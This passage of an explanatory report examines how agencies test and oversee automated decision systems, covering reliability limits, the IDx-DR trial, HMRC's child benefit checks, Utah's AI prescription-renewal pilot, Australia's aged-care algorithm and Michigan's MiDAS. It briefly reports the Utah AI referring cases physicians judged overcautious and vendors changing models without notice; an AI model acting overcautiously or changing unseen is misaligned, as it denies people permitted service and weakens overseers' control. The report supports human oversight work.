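In practice, developers rely on the techniques that the standard recommends for each level. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what these techniques show about how reliable a system is. A benefit agency that borrows the levels would have the same problem. Independent checks and good methods probably reduce errors, but an agency that wants to claim it makes fewer than 100 wrong decisions a year has to measure how many it makes.

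### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The best-known statement of the limits of testing is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still not be enough to estimate the failure rate well.

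Some engineers hoped to save time by recording how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extending the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. The extended curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

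Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how well a failure-free run predicts future reliability. If engineers know nothing else about a system, one that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Other evidence also gives limited assurance. If a supplier's methods have produced eight sufficiently reliable systems out of eight, and the buyer had no prior opinion of those methods, the ninth system has a 9 in 10 chance of being reliable enough.

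Writing the program twice and comparing the results doesn't remove the limit either. If each version were wrong on one case in 1,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong together only once in a million cases. But experiments have shown that separately written programs fail together more often than that, partly because programmers find the same cases hard. An agency that uses a second program as its test oracle therefore can't assume that the two programs' errors are unrelated.

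*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini denied in 2011 that they had set a fixed numerical limit. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can gather.

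Running enough tests is much easier for benefit software than for a flight computer. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly, which includes a program that decides each claim once. At a tenth of a second per case, 30,000 tests take 50 minutes. But testers also need to know the right answers, and if a caseworker needs 20 minutes to work out each one, the same tests take 10,000 hours. A second program can produce the answers almost immediately, but then doubts about the oracle, the source of the expected answers, start to matter more than the number of tests, as Littlewood and Strigini warn in a later paper about simulation that takes little effort.

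The same arithmetic applies to learned systems, but testers have no readable rule to help them. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car would need to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as the average driver. A new version of its software would restart the count. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on those that use generative AI. The paper describes testing every conceivable input as impractical, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is exploring an approach modelled on how doctors are trained, in which developers first test a device's knowledge and safety on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in real or realistic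 clinical conditions.

### The trial of IDx-DR

The testing of an earlier medical system, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), is a good example of how to test a learned model. The system checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. An employee at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the disease is more than mild, without a doctor reading the photographs. Patients with more than mild disease should see an eye specialist. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

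Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, set targets in advance for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. The zero-failure bound was of little use here because nobody expected the software to be right every time. The FDA advised on the design, and the software's maker paid for the trial.

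| | Minimum to rule out | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

To succeed, the trial had to show that both rates were above the minimum, and it did so comfortably. Both estimates also exceeded the targets, as Abràmoff and colleagues say, but the interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be a little under the target of 85 per cent.

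The researchers enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and obtained full results for 819. The software found the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and missed 25. It cleared 556 of the other 621 and wrongly flagged 65. Partway through, the researchers began to seek out people with poor blood-sugar control because too few participants had the disease. Small groups need this heavier sampling, and the researchers had planned in advance to correct the specificity figure.

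The trial also had safeguards against bias in the software's favour. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the maker away from the results. The experts who graded the reference photographs never saw the software's output, and the clinic staff who operated it had no experience of eye photography and only four hours of training. Forty people had no reference grade, but even if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent and specificity 89.8 per cent.

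The zero-failure bound is still useful for the most serious cases. The software detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but this result is compatible with missing up to 17 per cent of such patients. The trial also found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian.

An almost identical version had detected 97 per cent of cases on a laboratory set of images, ten points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the test oracle. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same photographs that the software analysed, whereas the trial's experts had wider, three-dimensional photographs that could reveal disease not visible in the software's images. The choice of oracle can make an even larger difference. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*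 describes a Dutch study in which the software's sensitivity was 91 per cent under one grading standard and 68 per cent under another.

Conditions in use also affect how often software gives a result. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital. It had given a result for 96.1 per cent of the patients with a reference grade in the American trial, but did so for only 63.4 per cent in the German hospital. The American staff could retake poor photographs and widen the pupils with eye drops, which almost a quarter of patients needed, but the German study allowed neither. The patients without a result were also older, averaging over 60, compared with 46 for the rest. An agency would see the same pattern if its software worked well on complete files and older claimants more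 often sent incomplete ones.

### What American regulators ask for now

The federal rule for this kind of software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires makers to report sensitivity and specificity for each result the device gives, with confidence intervals, and to test the device under the conditions in which clinics will use it. They must also report how often positive and negative results are right, which depends on the base rate. In the trial, about 73 per cent of positive results were right.

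The rule also requires makers to measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. It forbids them from treating several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. It sets no minimum sensitivity or number of patients, so the maker and the FDA have to settle both for each device.

Makers must also draw up a protocol for judging which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance from August 2025 explains how makers can agree a plan for future changes, so that they don't need a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). This is sensible, provided the plan requires new tests as demanding as the old ones.

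For generative AI, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). If a benefit agency did the same and launched after 300 clean tests instead of 3,000, as many as 1,000 households a year could receive a wrong decision under the zero-failure bound, and monitoring would find those errors only after they had happened. That may be acceptable when the agency can find and reverse a mistake within days, but not when a family could lose its home.

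## Moving from a pilot to full operation

An agency can limit the harm from undiscovered errors by applying a new system to only a few people while the agency is still finding faults, and to more people as the evidence that the system works gets stronger.

### From silent running to a full caseload

Suppose the agency wants to launch the harshest version of the invented benefit, which cancels awards automatically. It could proceed in six steps:

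1. Run the software silently. For two months it processes every live claim, but caseworkers decide as before and never see its output. Testers investigate every disagreement, along with a random sample of cases where the software and the caseworker agreed.
2. Pilot the software on 50 random cases a week, with a caseworker checking each cancellation before it takes effect.
3. Before the pilot starts, write down which results would justify expanding it and which would stop it. The agency might expand after 300 finished cases without a wrongful cancellation, and stop after two wrongful cancellations in a week.
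4. Cap the number of new cases at each stage, and raise the cap only when enough cases from that stage have finished.
5. After any change, repeat every test whose result the change could affect.
6. Name one person who must approve each change in writing.

Silent running doesn't take away any household's benefit, and it reveals faults that invented test cases can't, such as a care home that never reports when a resident leaves. But nobody gets a letter during a silent run, so only the pilot can show whether households understand the letter.

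The cap limits the damage from an error that the earlier steps missed. If the software wrongly cancels one award in five and the agency takes six weeks to notice, 60 households lose their awards under a cap of 50 cases a week, compared with 6,000 at 5,000 cases a week.

Most teams know to rerun their tests when a programmer edits the code. Old results can also stop being valid while the code stays the same:

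| What changes | Example | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or model | The income limit rises, or a supplier revises the model | All stored test cases, including those that passed before |
| Data | Care homes report residents monthly instead of weekly | A silent run on the new data, with checks on a sample of the people it flags |
| Staff | Temporary workers replace experienced caseworkers | The same sample of files, given to both groups |
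| Letters and forms | A two-page form grows to ten pages | Each version sent to a random half of a small group, to compare replies |

### The British child benefit checks

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, changed the data, the staff and the letter to claimants when it expanded a child benefit check from a pilot to a national rollout. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so payments to a family that moves abroad can continue for years. To find such families, HMRC asked the Home Office to match claimants against airline passenger records.

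These records list people who intended to fly, including some who then cancelled. The Home Office warned HMRC not to determine anyone's residence from the records alone, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked payroll records for signs of a continuing job in the UK and removed 527 people, 12 per cent of the matches. Other checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed another 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopped their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

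HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff for the rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. The payroll check takes judgement, because a payroll record may show an occupational pension or a foreign employer instead of a job in Britain. HMRC decided the check was too hard for the temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

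HMRC also rewrote the letter. The pilot had shown that it needed more information from people with rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, so it sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to every claimant who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It did not test the letter first. HMRC can't say how many people received it but believes they were the majority.

The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered the previous five years, a change in the data that nobody had decided to make. The share of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so HMRC did not discover the change until after the rollout had begun.

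By October 2025, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped payments in every case. Some of these claimants had cancelled a trip, or had flown out and come back by ferry. Others had flown from Northern Ireland and returned overland through the Republic. In some cases, the child was born after the supposed absence.

HMRC could have predicted much of this from its own pilot. The payroll check had cleared about 13 per cent of the matches that reached it, so moving the check would leave roughly 3,000 of 23,794 families without money until somebody checked their payroll records. When HMRC did check the records, it cleared 5,327 families. Checking them before sending any letters would have been a silent run, with no effect on the families.

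### Why the share of ineligible claimants fell

The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that payroll checks cleared.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
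| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC's own figure for the pilot was 61 per cent, because HMRC divided the same 2,245 ineligible claimants by the 3,656 enquiries it had opened, leaving out the people the payroll check had already cleared. Leaving them out of the rollout figure too gives about 49 per cent, so the share of ineligible claimants fell between the pilot and the rollout on either measure.

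Moving the payroll check can't by itself explain the fall from 54 to 38 per cent, because a working mother counts as one match, and as eligible, whether HMRC clears her before or after opening an enquiry. The move does explain why she lost her benefit until she was cleared.

The later payroll check was also simpler than the pilot's. HMRC says it was less robust and favoured claimants, so it may have cleared some people who had moved abroad. But even if the stricter check would again have cleared 13 per cent, and all the extra people the simpler check cleared were ineligible, the ineligible share would still have been only about 48 per cent.

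HMRC mainly attributes the fall to its decision, after the trouble started, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The National Audit Office considers it likely that this lowered the standard of evidence. The change may have let some ineligible people keep their benefit. It may also have helped eligible people who would have given up on the paperwork, in which case the pilot's 54 per cent was too high. HMRC ended payments to anyone who didn't reply, and the pilot's two outcomes account for all 3,656 enquiries, so its "ineligible" group presumably includes people who lived in Britain but never answered the letter.

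The longer look-back is another plausible cause, since a family that spent four months abroad in 2021 and then came home could match in 2025. But a five-year window should also have produced more matches, and HMRC saw no increase. To tell these explanations apart, HMRC could compare recent absences with older ones and ask a random sample of those who confirmed by phone for full evidence.

### Who approved the changes

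Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to move the payroll check and lengthen the letter. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the staff had felt empowered to make these decisions themselves. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes.

A cross-government board also reviewed the pilot that summer and recommended a wider rollout based on its results. HMRC had already decided to change the process used in the pilot but didn't tell the board. Its agreements didn't require it to, because the board's remit covered data sharing, not how HMRC used the data.

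HMRC started slowly, opening 200 to 400 new enquiries in most weeks. By mid-September it had opened about 2,000, but its weekly figures imply that it had closed only about 250 of them. It then went from 268 new enquiries in one week to 1,438 in the next, before it could tell from most of the early cases whether the process worked. Around the middle of October, HMRC became aware of the problem through a rise in phone calls. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped opening new ones only at the end of the month. A written stopping condition based on calls per open case might have prevented that last surge.

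In total, 14,156 claimants in the rollout turned out to be eligible or had a payroll record that cleared them. The National Audit Office's press summary gives "over 8000", which leaves out the payroll cases. HMRC apologised and had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026. It could not say how long families had waited on average for their money.

HMRC puts the gross savings from the rollout at £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The estimate is based on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. That is about four and a half years of benefit for a family with one child, so the figure presumably includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have made in later years. HMRC has not yet calculated the cost of fixing the problems.

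The checks resumed in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new cases a week, which HMRC raised to 100 in the second half of April. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. Staff check payroll records first, and the matching includes ferry and rail journeys. At the restart, a separate team checked the handling of every case. A new working group decides when to raise the cap. It will face pressure to do so, because HMRC's original forecast assumed 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. If 38 per cent of matches are ineligible, finding that many would take nearly 200,000 investigations, or about 760 a week.

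### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages of a trial of an AI system that renews prescriptions, and who may change the trial. Doctronic, a health technology company, developed the system. The state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company if it keeps to the agreement. Both sides signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension.

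A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system compares her answers with a database of dispensed prescriptions. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer her to a physician, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances and injections. Physicians review fewer of the system's decisions at each phase:

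| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from the contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be much stronger evidence than a review of 250 patients in all. If each of those 250 patients took a single medicine, there would be little more than one patient per drug. Even 250 renewals without a mistake would be consistent with an error rate of 1.2 per cent, and they could all be for common drugs such as statins.

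The system must refer a case if it falls outside clinical guidelines, if the information conflicts or if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The state can end the trial at any time and for any reason.

The conditions for moving to the next phase are vaguer. The contract lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) says Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in one phase before the next begins. Without a pass mark, officials will have to decide what counts as consistent after they have seen the results.

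### Results and objections

Before the trial, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. Renewing a long-term prescription is a different task, so the trial's own figures matter more. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and considered 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

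Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure of 97 per cent, which counts renewals that either the first or a second physician found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. A fairer method would also send the second physician a sample of the renewals that the first had approved, without revealing the first physician's opinion.

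Both physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new rash, the rash would be missing from the file and a reviewer might well approve the renewal. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, presented to the medical licensing board, report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That is encouraging, but if all the reviewers rely on the AI's notes, they could all miss the same problem.

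About three months into the trial, Utah had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, and there was no robust evidence yet that patients benefited. After about seven months, the trial was still in its first phase. The published results don't include the number of cases, so outsiders can't tell whether this was because few patients had used the system or because the state wanted more evidence.

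In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the trial and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The members argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor looks for side effects and drug interactions and checks that the dose is still right. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, but this answers the objection only for the first phase. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

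Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* the example of a patient who mentions a headache while asking for a prescription renewal. He said a clinician would consider whether the drug had caused the headache, and he doubts that an AI should make that judgement.

Another concern is that the system doesn't require a patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such records matter most in long-term care, the kind the trial covers. The state still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment. It argued that requiring either would shut out some patients, noting that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that the list of drugs already excludes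 those that need routine laboratory tests.

That last argument is weak. The same memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. It also proposes requiring current laboratory results for three blood thinners and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. The state's slides for the licensing board later reported that one drug had come off the list. So while physicians were still reviewing every renewal, they found drugs on the approved list that needed more safeguards, which is a good argument for a long first phase.

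Changes to the system need their own phase. If the system starts asking patients on blood thinners about unusual bruising, earlier renewals of those drugs are not evidence of how it handles the answers. The count of reviewed patients should restart for blood thinners, but not for eye drops, which the new question doesn't affect.

### When the model changes without notice

Under the Utah contract, the director of the state's AI office must approve changes to Doctronic's plan in writing. But the plan provides for "regular updates" to safety settings and for using clinical outcomes to train the AI, and the contract does not explicitly require retesting after either. One of the founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could be a small software change that greatly affects patients. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy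 and law, has warned of such "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than the original product received.

Changes are even harder to control when an organisation uses a model on a supplier's computers. Its staff may not know that anything has changed, as when most of Claude Opus 4.6's errors on the invented spacecraft law vanished within weeks. Testing only after announced changes would miss this, so the organisation has to test on a schedule.

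To check updates, the organisation using the system needs a set of files with known answers, which it keeps from the supplier, and a record of how the approved version did on each. If an update causes errors on one file in a hundred, a random set of 50 files has only about a 39 per cent chance of including an affected file, compared with 95 per cent for a set of 300. The set needs extra files from small groups, such as families with a member in residential care. The organisation also needs to run each file several times, both at approval and at every retest. A single wrong answer may be chance, but if a file used to pass ten runs out of ten and now passes six, an update has probably affected it.

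The testing schedule determines how many people an undetected update can affect. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and is tested weekly, an update could affect up to about 1,900 decisions before the next test. When a test fails, the agency should send new claims to caseworkers and reopen the decisions made since the last test the system passed. It can reopen them only if it has stored the input, output and time of each decision, along with any version label the supplier provides.

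The agency can avoid much of this work by negotiating with the supplier before signing. The contract should guarantee a dated version, notice of its withdrawal and a period when both the old and new versions are available. During that period the agency can keep using the old version while running the new one on live claims without acting on its results, and the person responsible for approving changes can examine every case where the two versions' results differ.

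## Human review and the power to override

In many organisations, the last safeguard is a person who reviews the software's output before it takes effect and may have the power to override it. Organisations often add this step without deciding what the reviewer should achieve, which makes it hard to tell whether they succeed.

### What a reviewer is for

A reviewer may be there to catch the system's errors. If misplaced brackets make the software refuse a household with an income of 1,400 and a daughter in care, a caseworker who knows the rule can see that the refusal is wrong.

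A human reviewer may be there to decide cases the rule did not foresee, such as that of a disabled son who spends half the year in a state-funded hospital.

A reviewer may instead be there to bear responsibility, so that a claimant can complain about a named official and a court can ask that official for reasons. It is fair to hold her responsible only if she could have changed the result. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses its title term for a person who is blamed when a system she barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

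In a rule-based system, human review matters most for unforeseen cases. Testing finds coding errors with less effort than human review does, and correcting the code once fixes the error in every case. But the agency can't use a test to decide what to do about the hospital.

Catching errors matters most with a learned model, because even a good model is often wrong about individuals and a reviewer can find facts that didn't go into the score. A phone call, for example, may reveal that a suspicious payment was holiday pay. Catching errors also matters most with a language-model system, provided the reviewer works from the original documents and the log, not the model's summary.

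Somebody should bear responsibility for all of these systems. But naming an official doesn't correct a single file.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

In Australia's aged-care assessments, a trained assessor fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool but can't change the resulting funding level. The answers cover the older person's physical, cognitive and social needs. The form has up to 11 validated instruments, including a mobility test, a depression scale and two incontinence scales, and the assessor uses those that apply.

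One algorithm sets the funding level, and a second assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. The assessor still prepares a support plan and can approve some services within the limits set by these results. SocialMag describes a complaint from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A correct funding level would have helped her little during that wait.

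The software has an override function, but assessors must not use it to change a person's level, for example from 3 to 4. That instruction is in the November 2025 assessment manual, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released in 2026. Deleting the instruction would not restore the power to override, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that current law does not allow anyone to substitute a different result.

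The government argues that aged-care money is limited and that an algorithm shares it out consistently, by clinical need. By the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help already approved for them, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. If an assessor in one town is generous, somebody elsewhere may wait longer. Overrides could also favour families who argue well.

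But the algorithm gives consistent results only when it receives the same answers, and assessors choose the answers. Two assessors can watch the same man struggle out of a chair and record different degrees of difficulty. A ban on overrides also gives a conscientious assessor a reason to exaggerate on the form until the algorithm produces the level she thinks is right. An override with written reasons would at least record the disagreement.

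### What the trials had covered

The department's evidence for the tool begins with a three-month trial from April 2023, which collected 22,002 assessments, mainly to provide data for refining the classification system. A consultancy, Taylor Fry, reviewed the data and mainly considered whether they were suitable for building a system that would operate alongside funding assessments rather than set funding directly. Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run such a system for a period without any effect on funding. The review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

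The depression scale and both incontinence scales were also each completed by fewer than 3 per cent of participants (under 660 people). Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for using them, but an algorithm built from these data would still have been based on little information about the people who did.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the department also cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the classification algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps reconcile the department's account with evidence at a Senate hearing, reported by Aged Care Guide, that the algorithm was never trialled before its rollout. The questions had been through a large trial, but the algorithm that now sets funding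 under the new law had not.

### The Ombudsman's findings

Anderson's report of 26 October 2026 concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He found that the public could not tell from the available information how answers turn into a result. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on review rights and published business rules, and the other on a body to audit automated decisions.

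*Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, a UA.News summary of a Guardian report, says the department had not verified that all the assessors who enter the answers held the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the case for consistency, because an unqualified assessor's mistakes go straight into the calculation. It also complicates the case for overrides, because the same assessor would use them.

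The report makes ten recommendations, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The main one is to change the law so that a delegate can substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. Others are to explain more clearly how to seek a review and to strengthen audits. Anderson also wants an independent clinical evaluation.

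Anderson's investigation supports strong conclusions about the process, but it can't establish the error rate because he didn't test clinical accuracy or count wrong results. It also can't show that assessors with an override would do better.

Requests for review are a poor substitute for that measurement. By March 2026, 989 people had asked for a review, compared with 178 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, according to SBS News. Of 606 finished cases, 132 (22 per cent) needed reassessing. Aged Care Guide also reports that reviewers varied or set aside 132 results, and that they affirmed 92. Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of results, excluding requests that were withdrawn or had no legal standing. Neither percentage is the tool's error rate, because people ask for a review when they already think the result is wrong.

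The department could get a better measurement with little effort by asking assessors, in a random sample of cases, to record the level they would choose before the tool shows its own. The recorded level would have no effect on funding. After a few months, the department would know how often assessors disagree with the tool and whether they usually favor a higher or lower level. Independent clinicians could then examine the disagreements.

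### A review afterwards or an override at the time

The government has so far preferred to add ways of correcting a result later. From 29 June 2026, a form with a clear input error could go back to the assessor. A further editing function followed, and The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert's view that this function avoids the deeper questions about the tool. These changes help if somebody ticked the wrong box, but not if a person's answers are right and the level they are given is wrong.

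Since July, assessors have also been able to refer complex cases to the department, but the Ombudsman doubted that this was sufficient. In October the government announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. The department only "noted" the recommendation to change the law.

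In November the Senate's Community Affairs References Committee, which had been examining the *Support at Home Program* for a year, agreed with the Ombudsman. Its interim report has 19 recommendations, and Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) highlights the one that clinicians should be able to override the algorithms at the point of assessment. In the reply reported by HeadTopics, Aged Care Minister Sam Rae defended the growth of the budget and blamed delays on providers' capacity, but did not address the override.

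The committee is right to prefer an override at the assessment. A later review depends on an older and perhaps confused person noticing that her level is wrong, while the assessor has already seen her kitchen and stairs. Assessors should give a written reason for each override, and someone else should give a second opinion on a random sample of overrides, including those that lower the level.

### Michigan's fraud findings

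In Michigan, staff took part in some decisions, and many of those were also wrong. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The software compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they differed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. The system could issue a fraud finding against anyone who did not answer within ten days. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

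The agency later reviewed the findings made up to August 2015. Charette gives the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018):

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings | Share wrong | Number wrong (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The error rate was almost 50% lower in cases involving staff, but staff may not have caused the difference. Nobody assigned cases to them at random, so they may have received different cases, perhaps ones in which the claimant had replied and supplied evidence. Even with staff involved, more than two in five findings were wrong. The "some involvement" category can also include cases in which staff did very little.

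In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by claimants whose money it had seized. By then some of them had been fighting the agency for seven years.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

Reviewers also change decisions that were right, and these mistakes add up because most decisions are right to begin with. Suppose software makes 5,000 errors in 100,000 decisions and a reviewer looks at every case:

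| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Catches 40% of errors, spoils 1% of right decisions | 2,000 | 950 | 3,950 |
| Catches 40% of errors, spoils 3% of right decisions | 2,000 | 2,850 | 5,850 |

A reviewer who leaves 97 per cent of right decisions alone sounds careful, yet the agency would have made fewer errors without her. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and s the share of right decisions that she spoils. The share of wrong decisions after review is

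e(1 − c) + s(1 − e),

and review reduces errors only if

s < c × e / (1 − e).

If 5 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches 40 per cent of those errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions. If the software improves until only 1 per cent of its decisions are wrong, that limit falls to 0.4 per cent. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 1 per cent of correct decisions therefore helps before the improvement but does harm after it, raising the number of errors in 100,000 decisions from 1,000 to 1,590. In MiDAS, where 85 per cent of findings were wrong, a reviewer who caught 40 per cent of the errors would have reduced the total even if she had overturned every correct finding.

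Reviewing fewer cases often makes sense. Suppose the agency can pick out 10,000 doubtful cases that contain 3,000 of the 5,000 errors. The reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors and spoils 1 per cent of correct decisions would correct 1,200 errors and add 70, leaving 3,870. That is slightly better than reviewing everything, for a tenth of the work. It only works if the system or a person can identify the doubtful cases.

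Errors differ in how much harm they do, and a simple count doesn't reflect this. If a reviewer reads only refusals, the errors she adds are wrongful payments. An agency could reasonably accept several of those to save one family from losing its home, but it should state how many.

### Experiments on human oversight

Laws that require human oversight generally assume that people can do it. Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that the evidence contradicts this assumption. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier to defend a faulty system. He proposes that agencies show, with evidence, that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review before adopting the system.

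Bias is hard for reviewers to detect because each case can look reasonable on its own. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias in the final decisions, although participants' own biases still influenced those decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

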